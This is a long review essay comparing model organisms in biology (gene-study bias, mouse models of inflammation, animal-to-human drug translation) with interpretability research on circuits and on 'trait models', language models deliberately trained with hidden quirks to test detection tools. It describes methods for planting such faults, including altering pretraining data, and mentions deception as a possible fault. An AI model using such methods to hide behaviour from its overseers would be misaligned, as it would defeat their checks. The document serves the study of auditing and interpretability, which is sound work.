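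Morgan's group also relied on clear-cut traits. White eyes were useful for mapping genes because a fly either had them or didn't. Other mutants were much harder to work with. Truncate, a mutation that shortens the wings, never bred true, and Edgar Altenburg and Hermann Muller did not publish a full explanation until 1920. The trait depended on one main gene and on modifiers on other chromosomes.

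In 1918, Ronald Fisher showed how a trait such as height can vary smoothly and still follow Mendel's rules if many genes each have a small effect. Geneticists could not identify most of those genes until they could scan whole genomes. In a genome-wide association study, they compare the DNA of many people at hundreds of thousands of places and look for variants that correlate with a trait. In 2022, Loïc Yengo and colleagues combined data from 5.4 million people and found about 12,000 variants associated with height. Together these explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and less in other groups.

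The earlier work on single genes did identify genes relevant to height, since many of the height variants lie near genes in which rare mutations cause disorders of bone growth. But it was a poor guide to how many genes affect height and how much each one contributes. A clean circuit could likewise be right about what certain attention heads do but misleading about how many parts a typical behaviour needs.

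### The same few genes

Biologists also study some genes far more than others. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that the 16% of human genes first reported by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. Even under NIH grants meant for exploratory research, 5% of genes accounted for half of the publications.

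Stoeger and colleagues predicted fairly well how much biologists had published on a gene from its physical and biological properties alone, with a correlation of 0.64 between the predicted and actual rankings. Nearly all of the predictive accuracy came from 15 of the 430 properties, including gene length and how much of the gene's RNA and protein various tissues contain. Biologists had already suspected that these properties make a gene easier or harder to study with traditional methods. *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* likewise attributes the narrow focus mainly to properties that helped researchers before they could read whole genomes.

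The correlation rose to 0.87 when Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in other species. The choice of organism therefore seems to affect which human genes researchers study. Genes with no counterpart in the usual laboratory species receive less attention.

Biologists concentrate on these genes only partly because they matter most. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least-studied to be ones that people can't easily do without, or to turn up in genome-wide association studies, but they received about 13 times as much attention. *Human genes* (Dunham 2018), a commentary on the study, calls this the street light effect, after the joke about searching for lost keys where the light is best.

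Well-studied human genes differ from little-studied ones. Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, compared the 500 most-studied human genes with a random sample from outside the top 10,000. The well-studied genes were typically about four times as active, and their proteins had changed less since the human and macaque lineages separated. The little-studied genes were more often evolutionarily young and more often active in only a few tissues. These comparisons probably understate the differences, because the sample left out genes with fewer than ten publications. However, a random sample from within the top 10,000 was older on average than the 500 most-studied genes, so gene age does not rise steadily with the amount of study.

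The bias persists in reports of genome-wide experiments, even though these experiments test convenient and inconvenient genes alike. According to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, little-studied genes frequently turn up in the results, but researchers drop them when they summarise the experiment and write it up. The same thing happens within a model organism. *Selecting genes for analysis using historically contingent progress* combined 398 tables of results from 82 publications relevant to RNA silencing in *C. elegans*, and many genes appeared repeatedly although hardly anyone had studied them.

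*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reports that researchers in 2020 also mostly ignored the human genes that genome-wide data had linked to the new disease, unless those genes were already well studied. It was early to judge, since follow-up experiments take time. Still, even when an experiment samples genes without bias, the literature that follows can be biased toward the familiar ones.

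### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Interpretability researchers can sample a single task quite fairly, because a computer can generate many examples and search for a circuit for each one. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) used such searches to test two properties a circuit needs to describe how a network does a task. The same parts should recur in most examples of the task and differ from the parts used for other tasks.

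The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Li and Subramani ran them on five networks from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with up to four billion weights. For each task and network, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples, then measured the effects of ablation on 200 other examples.

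Li and Subramani's main search method, EAP-IG, ranks the parts of a network by comparing each example with a contrasting one, much as Tigges and colleagues ranked connections in Pythia. The top 10% of parts become the example's circuit. The circuit for the whole task consists of every part that appears in at least half of the examples' circuits. Li and Subramani ran the search both on single neurons and, at a coarser level, on attention heads and MLP blocks (an MLP block is all the neurons in one layer).

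*Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose that three examples have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Parts a, b and c each appear in at least two of them, so they form the task's circuit, and

reuse = (3/4 + 3/4 + 2/4) / 3 ≈ 67%

The *specificity gap* is the damage from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the circuits of other tasks. Suppose that a network gets 90% of additions right. Ablating the addition circuit lowers this to 30%, a drop of 60 points, while ablating the circuits for two other tasks lowers it to 50% and 40%, drops of 40 and 50 points. Then

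specificity gap = 60 − (40 + 50) / 2 = 15 points

If the gap is zero, the network's addition suffers just as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own.

The table gives the results for EAP-IG and for a second method, RelP, which estimates differently how much the output depends on each part.

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
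| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

At the coarser level, nearly the same parts recur in every example but are hardly specific to the task, while at the finer level the parts are task-specific but most of them change from one example to the next. Ablating the few neurons that do recur reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, by a margin of about half the networks' normal accuracy. The exceptions were true-or-false logic, where the networks were often not far above chance to begin with, and the indirect-object task, where ablating the shared neurons made no difference.

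The large size of the parts makes the near-zero gap at the coarser level less surprising. The smaller Gemma networks have only 26 MLP blocks, and an example's circuit typically contains at least 20 of them, so any two such circuits share at least 14. Removing most of a network's MLP blocks will also make it fail at almost any task, whichever task was used to select those blocks. The circuits in the Llama and Qwen networks contain more attention heads but also include most of the MLP blocks. The result is therefore better evidence that whole blocks are too coarse a unit than that the tasks share an algorithm.

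Li and Subramani also ablated only the parts that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. These ablations usually damaged the other task about as much as the task whose circuit was targeted. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. Addition therefore seems to depend on some parts that the other tasks need much less. A researcher who chose it for its clean result would be studying an atypical task.

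In one Gemma network, circuits made of features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and only somewhat more consistent, with an average reuse of 17% against 9%. This is less than might be expected of features, which can be spread over many neurons and so could combine the advantages of both levels. Results on the indirect-object task suggest one reason. Ablating the features that recurred across sentences left the network's accuracy at 100%, while ablating each sentence's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that those that select the name vary between sentences.

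The search method also strongly affects which parts a circuit includes. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they share by the number that appear in either. For heads and MLP blocks, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. One reason is that EAP-IG selects more MLP blocks than RelP does. A published list of a circuit's parts may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

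All six tasks have short answers that a program can check, and the networks are small by current standards. Larger networks may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

### Several mechanisms or several circuits

When neurons vary from one example to the next, the network may be solving the examples in different ways, or it may be solving them all in the same way while the search selects different parts from many that would work equally well. Two other studies from 2026 each provide evidence for one of these explanations.

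In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for several mechanisms within one task. They scored each circuit by its *faithfulness*, the share of the network's performance that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the whole network and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit.

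They began by deliberately mixing two tasks. Half of the examples were additions, and half were entity-binding questions, such as one that says the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, then asks what box D contains. In a Llama network, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks evidently rely on different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. High faithfulness therefore does not show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

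Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. They changed the sentence structure, the complexity or the kind of word, but kept the rule for the correct answer. In three networks, they tested whether the circuit for one variant also worked on another.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
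| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, because when only one circuit transfers, its mechanism may include the other. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. Some of the failures there are large. For example, in a Qwen network, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Other researchers have found that the indirect-object circuit changes with the search method and the wording of the prompt.

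In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a copying task in which a sequence of unrelated words begins to repeat and the network has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixture. With three fresh sets of words for each, they found 75 circuits across five Pythia networks. Their search method, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably changes the output.

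The circuits differed, but most of the variation came from the search itself. Depending on the network, the overlap between circuits from different frequency bands ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. Two circuits from the same band, found with different words, overlapped only 0.01 to 0.03 more.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the connections that appeared in only one band's circuits to the core shared by all the bands. These connections helped with words from other bands 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own, whereas specialised connections should have helped mainly with their own. In every network except the smallest, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' performance.

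The circuits could have looked interchangeable simply because the tests were unable to detect differences. To check this, the researchers trained small networks on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy a word from the prompt or look one up in a memorised table. In six of the networks, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the lookup on MLP blocks. When the researchers ran the same tests on these networks, they found two clearly different circuits, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

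The two studies are compatible because they changed different things about the examples. Replacing a common word with a rare one is less likely to require a new method than asking about the eighth item in a list instead of the first. The studies agree about copying, since every circuit for continuing a repeated sequence also transferred in the experiments by Rai and colleagues. They also agree that overlap is a weak guide to function. In those experiments, the median overlap was only slightly higher for pairs in which both circuits transferred (0.54) than for pairs in which neither did (0.45).

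Rai and colleagues would probably disagree with Bayat Makou and colleagues about how to interpret circuits that transfer better in one direction than the other. In the largest Pythia network, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues see such an asymmetry as a possible sign of different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Size cannot explain the failures that Rai and colleagues found, since they gave every circuit the same share of the network's connections. But they estimated the noise in their scores by resampling the test examples and didn't repeat the search, so some of the one-way failures could still reflect which connections the search happened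 to select.

A lenient test can also make an incomplete circuit look like a full explanation. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every part in it, including those the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the shared core this way, its accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

The low reuse of neurons that Li and Subramani measured could have either cause, or both. Researchers could test whether the neurons selected for one example are enough for the network to solve another. If they are, the variation comes mostly from the search. Otherwise, a description based on one group of examples may not apply to the rest of the task.

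### Counting the prompts that fail

Researchers rarely report how many behaviours they tried to explain before they found one with a clear circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) do give a figure in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic sold at the time, using a much wider range of prompts than most circuit studies, including poems, medical questions and attempts to get round the model's safety training.

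Lindsey and colleagues' method replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features from a second network trained to imitate them, and draws a graph of how the features influence one another on a particular prompt. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, its output changed to "Sacramento".

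"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. It describes its published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". A reader who saw only the Dallas example and others like it could easily assume that the method works on most prompts.

The figure is useful but rough. Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying. They also picked the prompts, so it is not a success rate for everyday use of the model. Even a successful graph covers only a small fraction of what the model does with the prompt. Many features in the graph have obvious roles, such as representing that the prompt is about numbers, and explain little about how the model reaches its particular answer.

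A failure to find a mechanism can also be ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues examined rhyming poems written by Claude. In about half of them, they found features for the rhyming word that were active before the line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the second network may have had no feature for the planned word. The three quarters of prompts without a satisfying explanation could similarly involve familiar mechanisms that the method missed, or mechanisms unlike any in the published examples.

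Yeast geneticists avoided some of this uncertainty by deleting nearly every gene, whether or not they expected an interesting result. Nobody can list every computation in a language model the way geneticists can list yeast genes, but researchers could draw prompts at random from ordinary text and decide beforehand what would count as an explanation. Their results would then include the prompts they failed to explain.

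## How well disease models match patients, and trained-in faults match natural ones

A mouse used as a surrogate for human patients, in Bolker's sense, has to match them closely in one disease, which is a stricter requirement than being typical of mammals. Trait models (the "model organisms" of AI safety papers) likewise have to match networks that developed a fault without anyone intending it.

### The dispute over inflamed mice

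Severe injuries and infections can cause inflammation throughout the body. By 2013, researchers had run nearly 150 clinical trials of treatments meant to block this response in critically ill patients, and all had failed. *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) tested how closely the standard mouse models resemble the human conditions.

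They measured gene activity in white blood cells from 244 burn patients, 167 patients with other severe injuries, and four healthy volunteers who had received a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial toxin that causes inflammation. Each condition had a mouse version, with 16 treated mice and 16 controls. They selected 4,918 genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in people and that had a measured counterpart in mice, whether or not the counterpart's activity changed. For each gene, they compared the largest change in people with the largest change in mice.

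The study measured agreement by R², the square of the correlation, which is 0 for unrelated responses and 1 for a perfect match. R² was 0.91 between the burn patients and the injured patients, but at most 0.09 between any human condition and any mouse model. Genes changed in the same direction in both species 47% to 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The three mouse models hardly resembled one another either, with an R² of at most 0.13. Even the four volunteers, who had no injuries, matched the injured patients far better than any mouse model did, with an R² of 0.47.

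Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. They kept only the genes that had changed significantly in both species, and found correlations between mice and humans of 0.43 to 0.68, with 77% to 93% of the genes changing in the same direction. *Pick one* (2014), a blog post about the dispute, quotes them calling the earlier failure "purely a result of the inappropriately biased methodologies".

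Both sets of figures can be right. They differ partly because Takao and Miyakawa did not square their correlations. Squaring them gives about 0.18 to 0.46, which is closer to 0.09 but still well above it. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from genes that change in patients but hardly change in mice. The mouse values for these genes are mainly noise around zero, so they are positive about as often as negative.

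Suppose that a share s of the genes that change in patients also change in mice, and that a share q of those change in the same direction. The other genes agree half the time by chance, so the overall agreement is

sq + (1 − s)/2

If 10% of the genes that change in human patients also respond in the mouse, 85% of those change in the same direction, and the rest match in direction half the time by chance, the overall agreement is 53.5%. That is within the range that Seok and colleagues reported. Takao and Miyakawa selected genes that changed in both species, so their result measures how often the shared changes agree in direction but not how much of the human response is shared. A mouse that shares only a small part of the human response is missing most of it, however well that part agrees.

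Choosing genes that changed in both species cannot by itself create agreement in direction, as long as the choice ignores direction. But 50% is the right baseline only if rises and falls are equally common. If 80% of the chosen genes rose in each species, two unrelated responses would agree in direction for 68% of the genes, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Leaving out genes with small changes also tends to raise the correlation between species, because noise affects those genes most.

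Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*, applied the shared-gene method to more of the datasets and found a significant correlation in 121 of 137 comparisons. Because nearly every pair passes, the test is also little help to a researcher deciding which mouse to use.

### What each choice of genes can justify

To measure how much of a human disease a mouse reproduces, researchers should count every gene that changes in patients, including those that don't change in the mouse. Using only the genes known to change in both species is reasonable for studying how those genes are regulated in the mouse.

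Most researchers, however, use mouse results to predict what will happen in people. They cannot restrict themselves to the shared genes, because identifying those genes requires the human results, which is the extrapolator's circle again. For prediction, the right set of genes is every gene that changes in the mouse. Seok and colleagues tried this as a check, and the correlations for the mouse data rose only slightly, to at most 0.22.

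That result counts against these particular mouse models, but not necessarily against mice in general, because the experiments differed in much more than species. The mice had burns on 25% of their skin, while the typical patient had burns on 53%. Gene activity returned towards normal within four days in the mice but took one to six months or more in the patients, who had also received drugs, blood and surgery. Mice also tolerate far more endotoxin than people do. The lethal dose for mice is usually 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram can put a person into shock. *Adding robustness to rigor and reproducibility for the three Rs* also questions the comparison of a varied group of people with uniform mice.

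In *A single-cell cytokine dictionary of human peripheral blood*, Oesinghaus, Becker and colleagues (2025) treated blood cells from 12 people with 90 different cytokines, proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other, and compared the results with those of a similar experiment on mice. In one type of white blood cell, responses to the cytokine interferon-β had a median correlation of 0.78 between people but only 0.19 between people and mice. As in the earlier dispute, the correlations rose markedly when they kept only the genes that changed in both species. Across the cytokines and cell types, an average of 11% of genes changed strongly in the same direction in both species, and 7% changed strongly in opposite directions.

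But the human cells had spent 24 hours in a dish with the cytokine, while the mouse cells came from living animals four hours after treatment. Oesinghaus and colleagues therefore also compared the mouse results with a second human dataset, recorded after six hours. The correlation was higher (0.45) than with their own 24-hour human data (0.34), so some of the apparent difference between species may have come from timing. The two human datasets correlated with each other at only 0.61, so that is a fairer standard for the mouse data than a perfect correlation.

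### How many treatments reach patients

Checking whether treatments that work in animals also work in people tests a surrogate more directly than comparing gene activity does, but the success rate depends heavily on which treatments researchers count. The review *Animal to human translation* describes a study by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues of 101 articles that proposed new treatments or preventive measures based on animal data. Clinical trials tested 16 of these, and 12 had positive results. The success rate was therefore 75% among those that reached a trial, but only 12% across all 101 articles.

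*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest count so far, combining 122 systematic reviews that cover 367 treatments for 54 diseases. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) is narrower and covers treatments for acute injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals.

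| Source | What the percentage is out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ineichen and colleagues | 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier | 50% reached any human study, 40% a randomised trial, 5% approval |
| Ineichen and colleagues | Treatments with at least five animal studies, and clinical results to compare | 86% agreement between positive results in animals and people |
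| Entwistle and colleagues | 1,257 animal studies | 20% led to a human trial |
| Entwistle and colleagues | 83 drugs that reached human trials | 3.6% newly approved for the use tested in animals |

The 50% and 40% figures mainly show how often someone thought a treatment was promising enough to test on people and found the money to do it. For approval, a treatment must also be safe and work in large trials, and a company must usually be willing to apply. A 5% approval rate therefore does not mean that animal experiments are wrong 95% of the time. Ineichen and colleagues counted the treatments covered by their reviews whether or not the animal results were good, although *The 5% Problem*, an article about how other researchers have used the 5% figure, describes it as the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals.

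The 5% also depends on which diseases the reviews covered. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels, including stroke, account for 166 of the 281 treatments, and only about 1% of those gained approval. Without them, the overall rate would be about 10%. For 31% of all the treatments with a human study, the first published animal experiment came after the first clinical one.

For each treatment, Ineichen and colleagues compared the share of animal studies with positive results to the share of clinical studies with positive results, then averaged these ratios to get the 86%. A treatment that did better in animals can therefore offset one that did better in people, so the average can look good even if the individual predictions are poor. They also accepted a positive result on any outcome and included small pilot studies. Drugs that fail in animals rarely reach people, so the figure doesn't measure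 how many useful drugs animal tests eliminate.

Animal studies and early human studies can often agree even when few treatments are approved, because a treatment can count as a success in both animals and humans for years before it fails. Ineichen and colleagues cite a review of 37 stroke treatments in which the measured benefit shrank between animal studies and early clinical trials, and again in the large trials that followed.

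The 3.6% from Entwistle and colleagues is a percentage of drugs that had already reached human trials, so it is not directly comparable to the 5%. It also uses a strict measure of success, which excludes the 29 of the 83 drugs that were approved for some other use. Only 15 of the 83 had definitely failed in trials. Many of the others were still experimental, or were supplements that nobody had submitted for approval.

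Poor animal experiments may explain some of the failures. Only 18% of the 1,257 studies clearly used an adequate method to randomize which animals were treated, and only 34% clearly hid this from the people who assessed the results. A drug that seems to heal rats in a study without these safeguards may never have healed them, in which case its failure in patients is not evidence that rats are unlike humans.

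### Making the mouse more like the patient

One response to these problems is to compare several animal models with patients and use the closest match. Weidner and colleagues did this with data from eight human and nine mouse studies of inflammation. Their method uses every measured gene rather than a selection, groups the genes into known pathways, and tests whether each pathway as a whole becomes more or less active. They then calculated how well the pathways that changed in one study predicted those that changed in another.

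Data from one human study predicted another with an average accuracy of 61%, 35 percentage points better than chance. Average accuracy was 48% between a mouse and a human study (19 points better than chance) and 44% between two mouse studies (11 points better). The mice therefore resembled the patients slightly more than they resembled one another. Some mouse models matched patients much better than others. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and mice with a bowel punctured so that its contents leaked out, matched most of the human studies about as well as the human studies matched one another (62%). Mice given endotoxin through a tube into the stomach did not match the human studies at all.

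The punctured-bowel model had an R² of only 0.03 in Seok and colleagues' gene-by-gene comparison, so a model can reproduce the general course of a response while getting many individual genes wrong. Whether that is good enough depends on whether a drug acts on a whole pathway or on one protein. The 62% is probably somewhat too high, because Weidner and colleagues picked the best models after seeing the results, and a fair test would use new patients.

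Another approach is to change how the mice live. Laboratories keep mice very clean, partly to standardise them, so the mice are exposed to few of the microbes that people encounter. In 2016 Lalit Beura, David Masopust and colleagues found that the immune cells of adult laboratory mice resembled those of newborn babies. After the mice shared cages with pet-shop mice and caught their infections, their immune cells looked more like those of adult humans.

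Stephan Rosshart and colleagues went further in 2019 by implanting embryos of a laboratory strain in wild mice. The offspring, called wildlings, had the genes of the laboratory strain and the microbes of their wild mothers. The team then repeated two animal experiments that had misled doctors. The better known tested an antibody similar to TGN1412, which caused life-threatening inflammation in six healthy volunteers in London in 2006. In ordinary laboratory mice, the similar antibody multiplied the cells that restrain the immune system, but in wildlings it caused inflammation instead. The other experiment tested a treatment that blocks an inflammatory protein. It protected laboratory mice from septic shock but not wildlings or patients.

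These results are impressive because the mice differed only in their microbes and upbringing, not in their genes. But the researchers chose both treatments because laboratory mice had responded to them differently from humans. To show that wildlings are better surrogates overall, they would also have to test treatments to which laboratory mice and humans respond alike, since wildlings might respond differently to some of those.

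*Humanized* mice carry human genes, cells or tissues. They resemble the yeast cells with human genes, but they are made to be better surrogates. For example, fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, had seemed safe in several animal species, but in a 1993 trial seven of 15 patients developed liver failure and five died. The likely reason is that human cells carry the drug into their mitochondria, where it does its damage, much more readily than rodent cells do. In 2014 Dan Xu and colleagues gave the drug to mice whose livers consisted largely of human cells, and these mice developed liver failure too.

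Humanizing a mouse changes only the part that researchers replace. Human immune cells transplanted into a mouse, for example, do not respond to all of the mouse's signalling proteins, so they may develop abnormally. Researchers also have to know which part to replace. By 2014 they knew that fialuridine damaged the human liver, but the doctors who ran the 1993 trial did not know this.

### The same quirk, trained in seven ways

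Researchers often use trait models to evaluate interpretability tools by training a known fault into a network and checking whether a tool can find it. The tool corresponds to the treatment tested in a disease model, and its success is informative only if it would work the same way on a natural fault.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested whether the answer depends on how researchers introduce the fault. They built 61 trait models from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. Each trait model had one of three harmless quirks: giving false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines in any military context.

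The researchers used seven training methods. Three continued training a finished network on sample conversations, documents that contained the quirk, or pairs of answers. The method that uses pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. Three more methods were the same but mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text. For the seventh, the researchers altered part of the data from one stage of OLMo's original training and ran that stage again. This method came closest to how a network might pick up a quirk during ordinary training.

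A network that shows its quirk more often might be easier to interpret for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the training until networks with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly always within six percentage points of the seventh version. Someone judging the networks only by their symptoms would have considered them equivalent.

For most combinations of a quirk and one of the four interpretability tools, some networks were substantially easier to interpret than others. The order of the methods from easiest to hardest also changed from one quirk to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The seventh version was usually among the hardest to interpret with steering and with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another network's activations. Mixing in unrelated text, which was supposed to make trait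 models more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with the oracles, it made two networks harder to interpret and two easier, and left four about the same.

Chance does not seem to explain the differences. Retraining the cake networks on the same data in two other orders barely changed the results, although the researchers ran this check on only one quirk. The source of the data mattered more. Networks trained on a new set of submarine examples, produced differently, showed the quirk just as often but were generally harder to interpret.

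The team also trained 96 more networks to imitate the outputs of networks with a quirk. On average, the oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in networks that had acquired it by imitating another trait model, compared with 41.1% in the originals. A tool's score on a single trait model may therefore depend as much on how that model was trained as on how good the tool is.

Seok and colleagues' three mouse models also differed from one another. If surrogates for the same target behave differently, they cannot all be good surrogates, but the differences do not show which is best. The seventh version of each quirk is a plausible candidate because of how it arose. But it was still planted by altering one stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues had no natural fault to compare it with. Their networks were also small and their quirks benign, and they caution that deception, for example,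 might give different results.

### Checking more than the fault

Medical researchers check whether a mouse with a human mutation is otherwise healthy, because an unrelated illness can make the results misleading. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose similar checks for trait models. In one of their examples, two of the cake networks from *The Model Organism Lottery* each showed the quirk 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other repeated itself.

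Wang and colleagues would accept a trait model only if it passes three checks:

- It shows the fault when it should and not otherwise. For a bias about age, this means comparing medical cases that are identical except for the patient's age.
- It keeps the general knowledge and conversational ability of the network it came from.
- Its ordinary output looks natural, and its activations do not give the fault away on unrelated text. To test the output, they ask another language model to tell the trait model's reasoning from the original network's. An accuracy of 50% means that it cannot.

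Wang and colleagues applied the checks to 80 published networks, each with a hidden rule for whether to buy a car. Relative to the original network, these scored 85.7% for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. Both scores recovered significantly when they retrained the networks with DPO. They also tried nine interpretability tools on the networks before and after retraining. One tool, the logit lens, which translates a network's internal activations into words, improved most on the networks whose general abilities had recovered most.

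The logit lens also worked better on the more capable of 19 networks from *The Model Organism Lottery*, with a correlation of 0.76 between its performance and their general knowledge. The networks share only three quirks, so they amount to fewer than 19 independent cases. The result is also hard to reconcile with Szablewski and colleagues' finding that their most realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret. The choice of tool may explain the difference, since that finding was clearest for oracles and steering, and the logit lens was an exception.

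Wang and colleagues then built their own trait models from a larger network, Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights. They trained each model to have one of three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, choosing aggressive treatment for the young, or giving lower doses to Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the network's medical accuracy than training it to imitate the biased answers directly. Adding general conversation to the training data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the networks picked up the style of the added text. With one source of conversations, 11.1% of their reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original network.

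The best results came from averaging the trait model's weights W₁ with the original network's weights W₀:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Setting q = 1 gives the trait model unchanged, and q = 0 gives the original. In one network with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and became too rare only at 0.6 and below. Over the range of q tested, medical accuracy recovered from 0.82 to 0.97, on a scale where the original network scores 1. A researcher can therefore undo much of the accidental damage without losing the fault.

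The evidence is less clear on whether passing the checks makes a trait model easier or harder to interpret. An automated investigator examined 163 of these networks, with and without interpretability tools, and its success depended strongly on which bias they had. For the racial bias, a tool similar to the logit lens found more information about the bias in networks with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, it found less in networks that conversed better (−0.40). Wang and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that researchers who train networks to score well on the checks could get high scores with little realism.

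The checks also measure realism by similarity to the original network, which may be the wrong standard. Ineichen and colleagues report that researchers often test stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. A trait model that differs from a healthy network by only one fault could be unrealistic in the same way, because whatever causes a natural fault may change other things too.

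Takao and Miyakawa could challenge Seok and colleagues' analysis because the data included patients. Neither of the 2026 studies has an equivalent, which would be a network that acquired the fault without anyone planting it. Researchers could start with such a network, train the same fault into others by several methods, and see which of these respond to interpretability tools as the natural case does. They would need to count the tools that work only on the trait models, because comparing only the tools that work on both would leave out s, the share of the response that carries over at all.

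## How organisms and networks come to be chosen

Researchers usually choose a species or a network before anyone has measured how well findings from it carry over to others. The rule biologists most often cite for this choice comes from the Danish physiologist August Krogh, who wrote in 1929 that "for a large number of problems there will be some animal of choice" on which they can be studied most conveniently.

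### Krogh's principle

Krogh's own example was a tortoise whose windpipe divides unusually high in the neck, which let him and his mentor Christian Bohr measure gas exchange in each lung separately. With further experiments on frogs, August and Marie Krogh showed that gases cross the lung by diffusion alone, and physiologists later extended the finding to mammals. Hans Krebs similarly used pigeon breast muscle to study how cells burn fuel, partly because its mitochondria survive mincing.

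Green, Dietrich and colleagues (2018), in *‘Extreme’ organisms and the problem of generalization*, call such animals Krogh organisms and contrast them with model organisms. Biologists expect a model organism to represent many species from the start. They choose a Krogh organism because one trait is easy to study in it, and only later compare species to learn whether the finding applies to others.

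Claims based on a Krogh organism therefore start out narrower. Biologists chose the animal for an unusual feature, and they know little else about it that would help them compare it with other species. How far their findings generalize depends largely on whether the unusual feature is also what they are studying. The tortoise's windpipe was odd, but the gas exchange in its lungs was ordinary. Desert rodents have extraordinarily long kidney loops, which let them produce very concentrated urine, so measurements of their kidneys do not apply directly to other mammals. The squid's giant axon seemed to offer a convenient way to study an ordinary process, as the tortoise's windpipe had, until neuroscientists found that the axon's overlapping currents were unusual too.

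Krogh recommended in the same lecture that biologists study each process in many species, so he did not mean the principle as a licence to generalise from one convenient animal. Researchers who adopt a model organism claim from the start that their findings will apply more widely, though at first they only expect this. Model organisms can also be inconvenient. *C. elegans* is a poor choice for recording from single cells, because most of its cells are tiny and the animal has a tough, pressurised skin.

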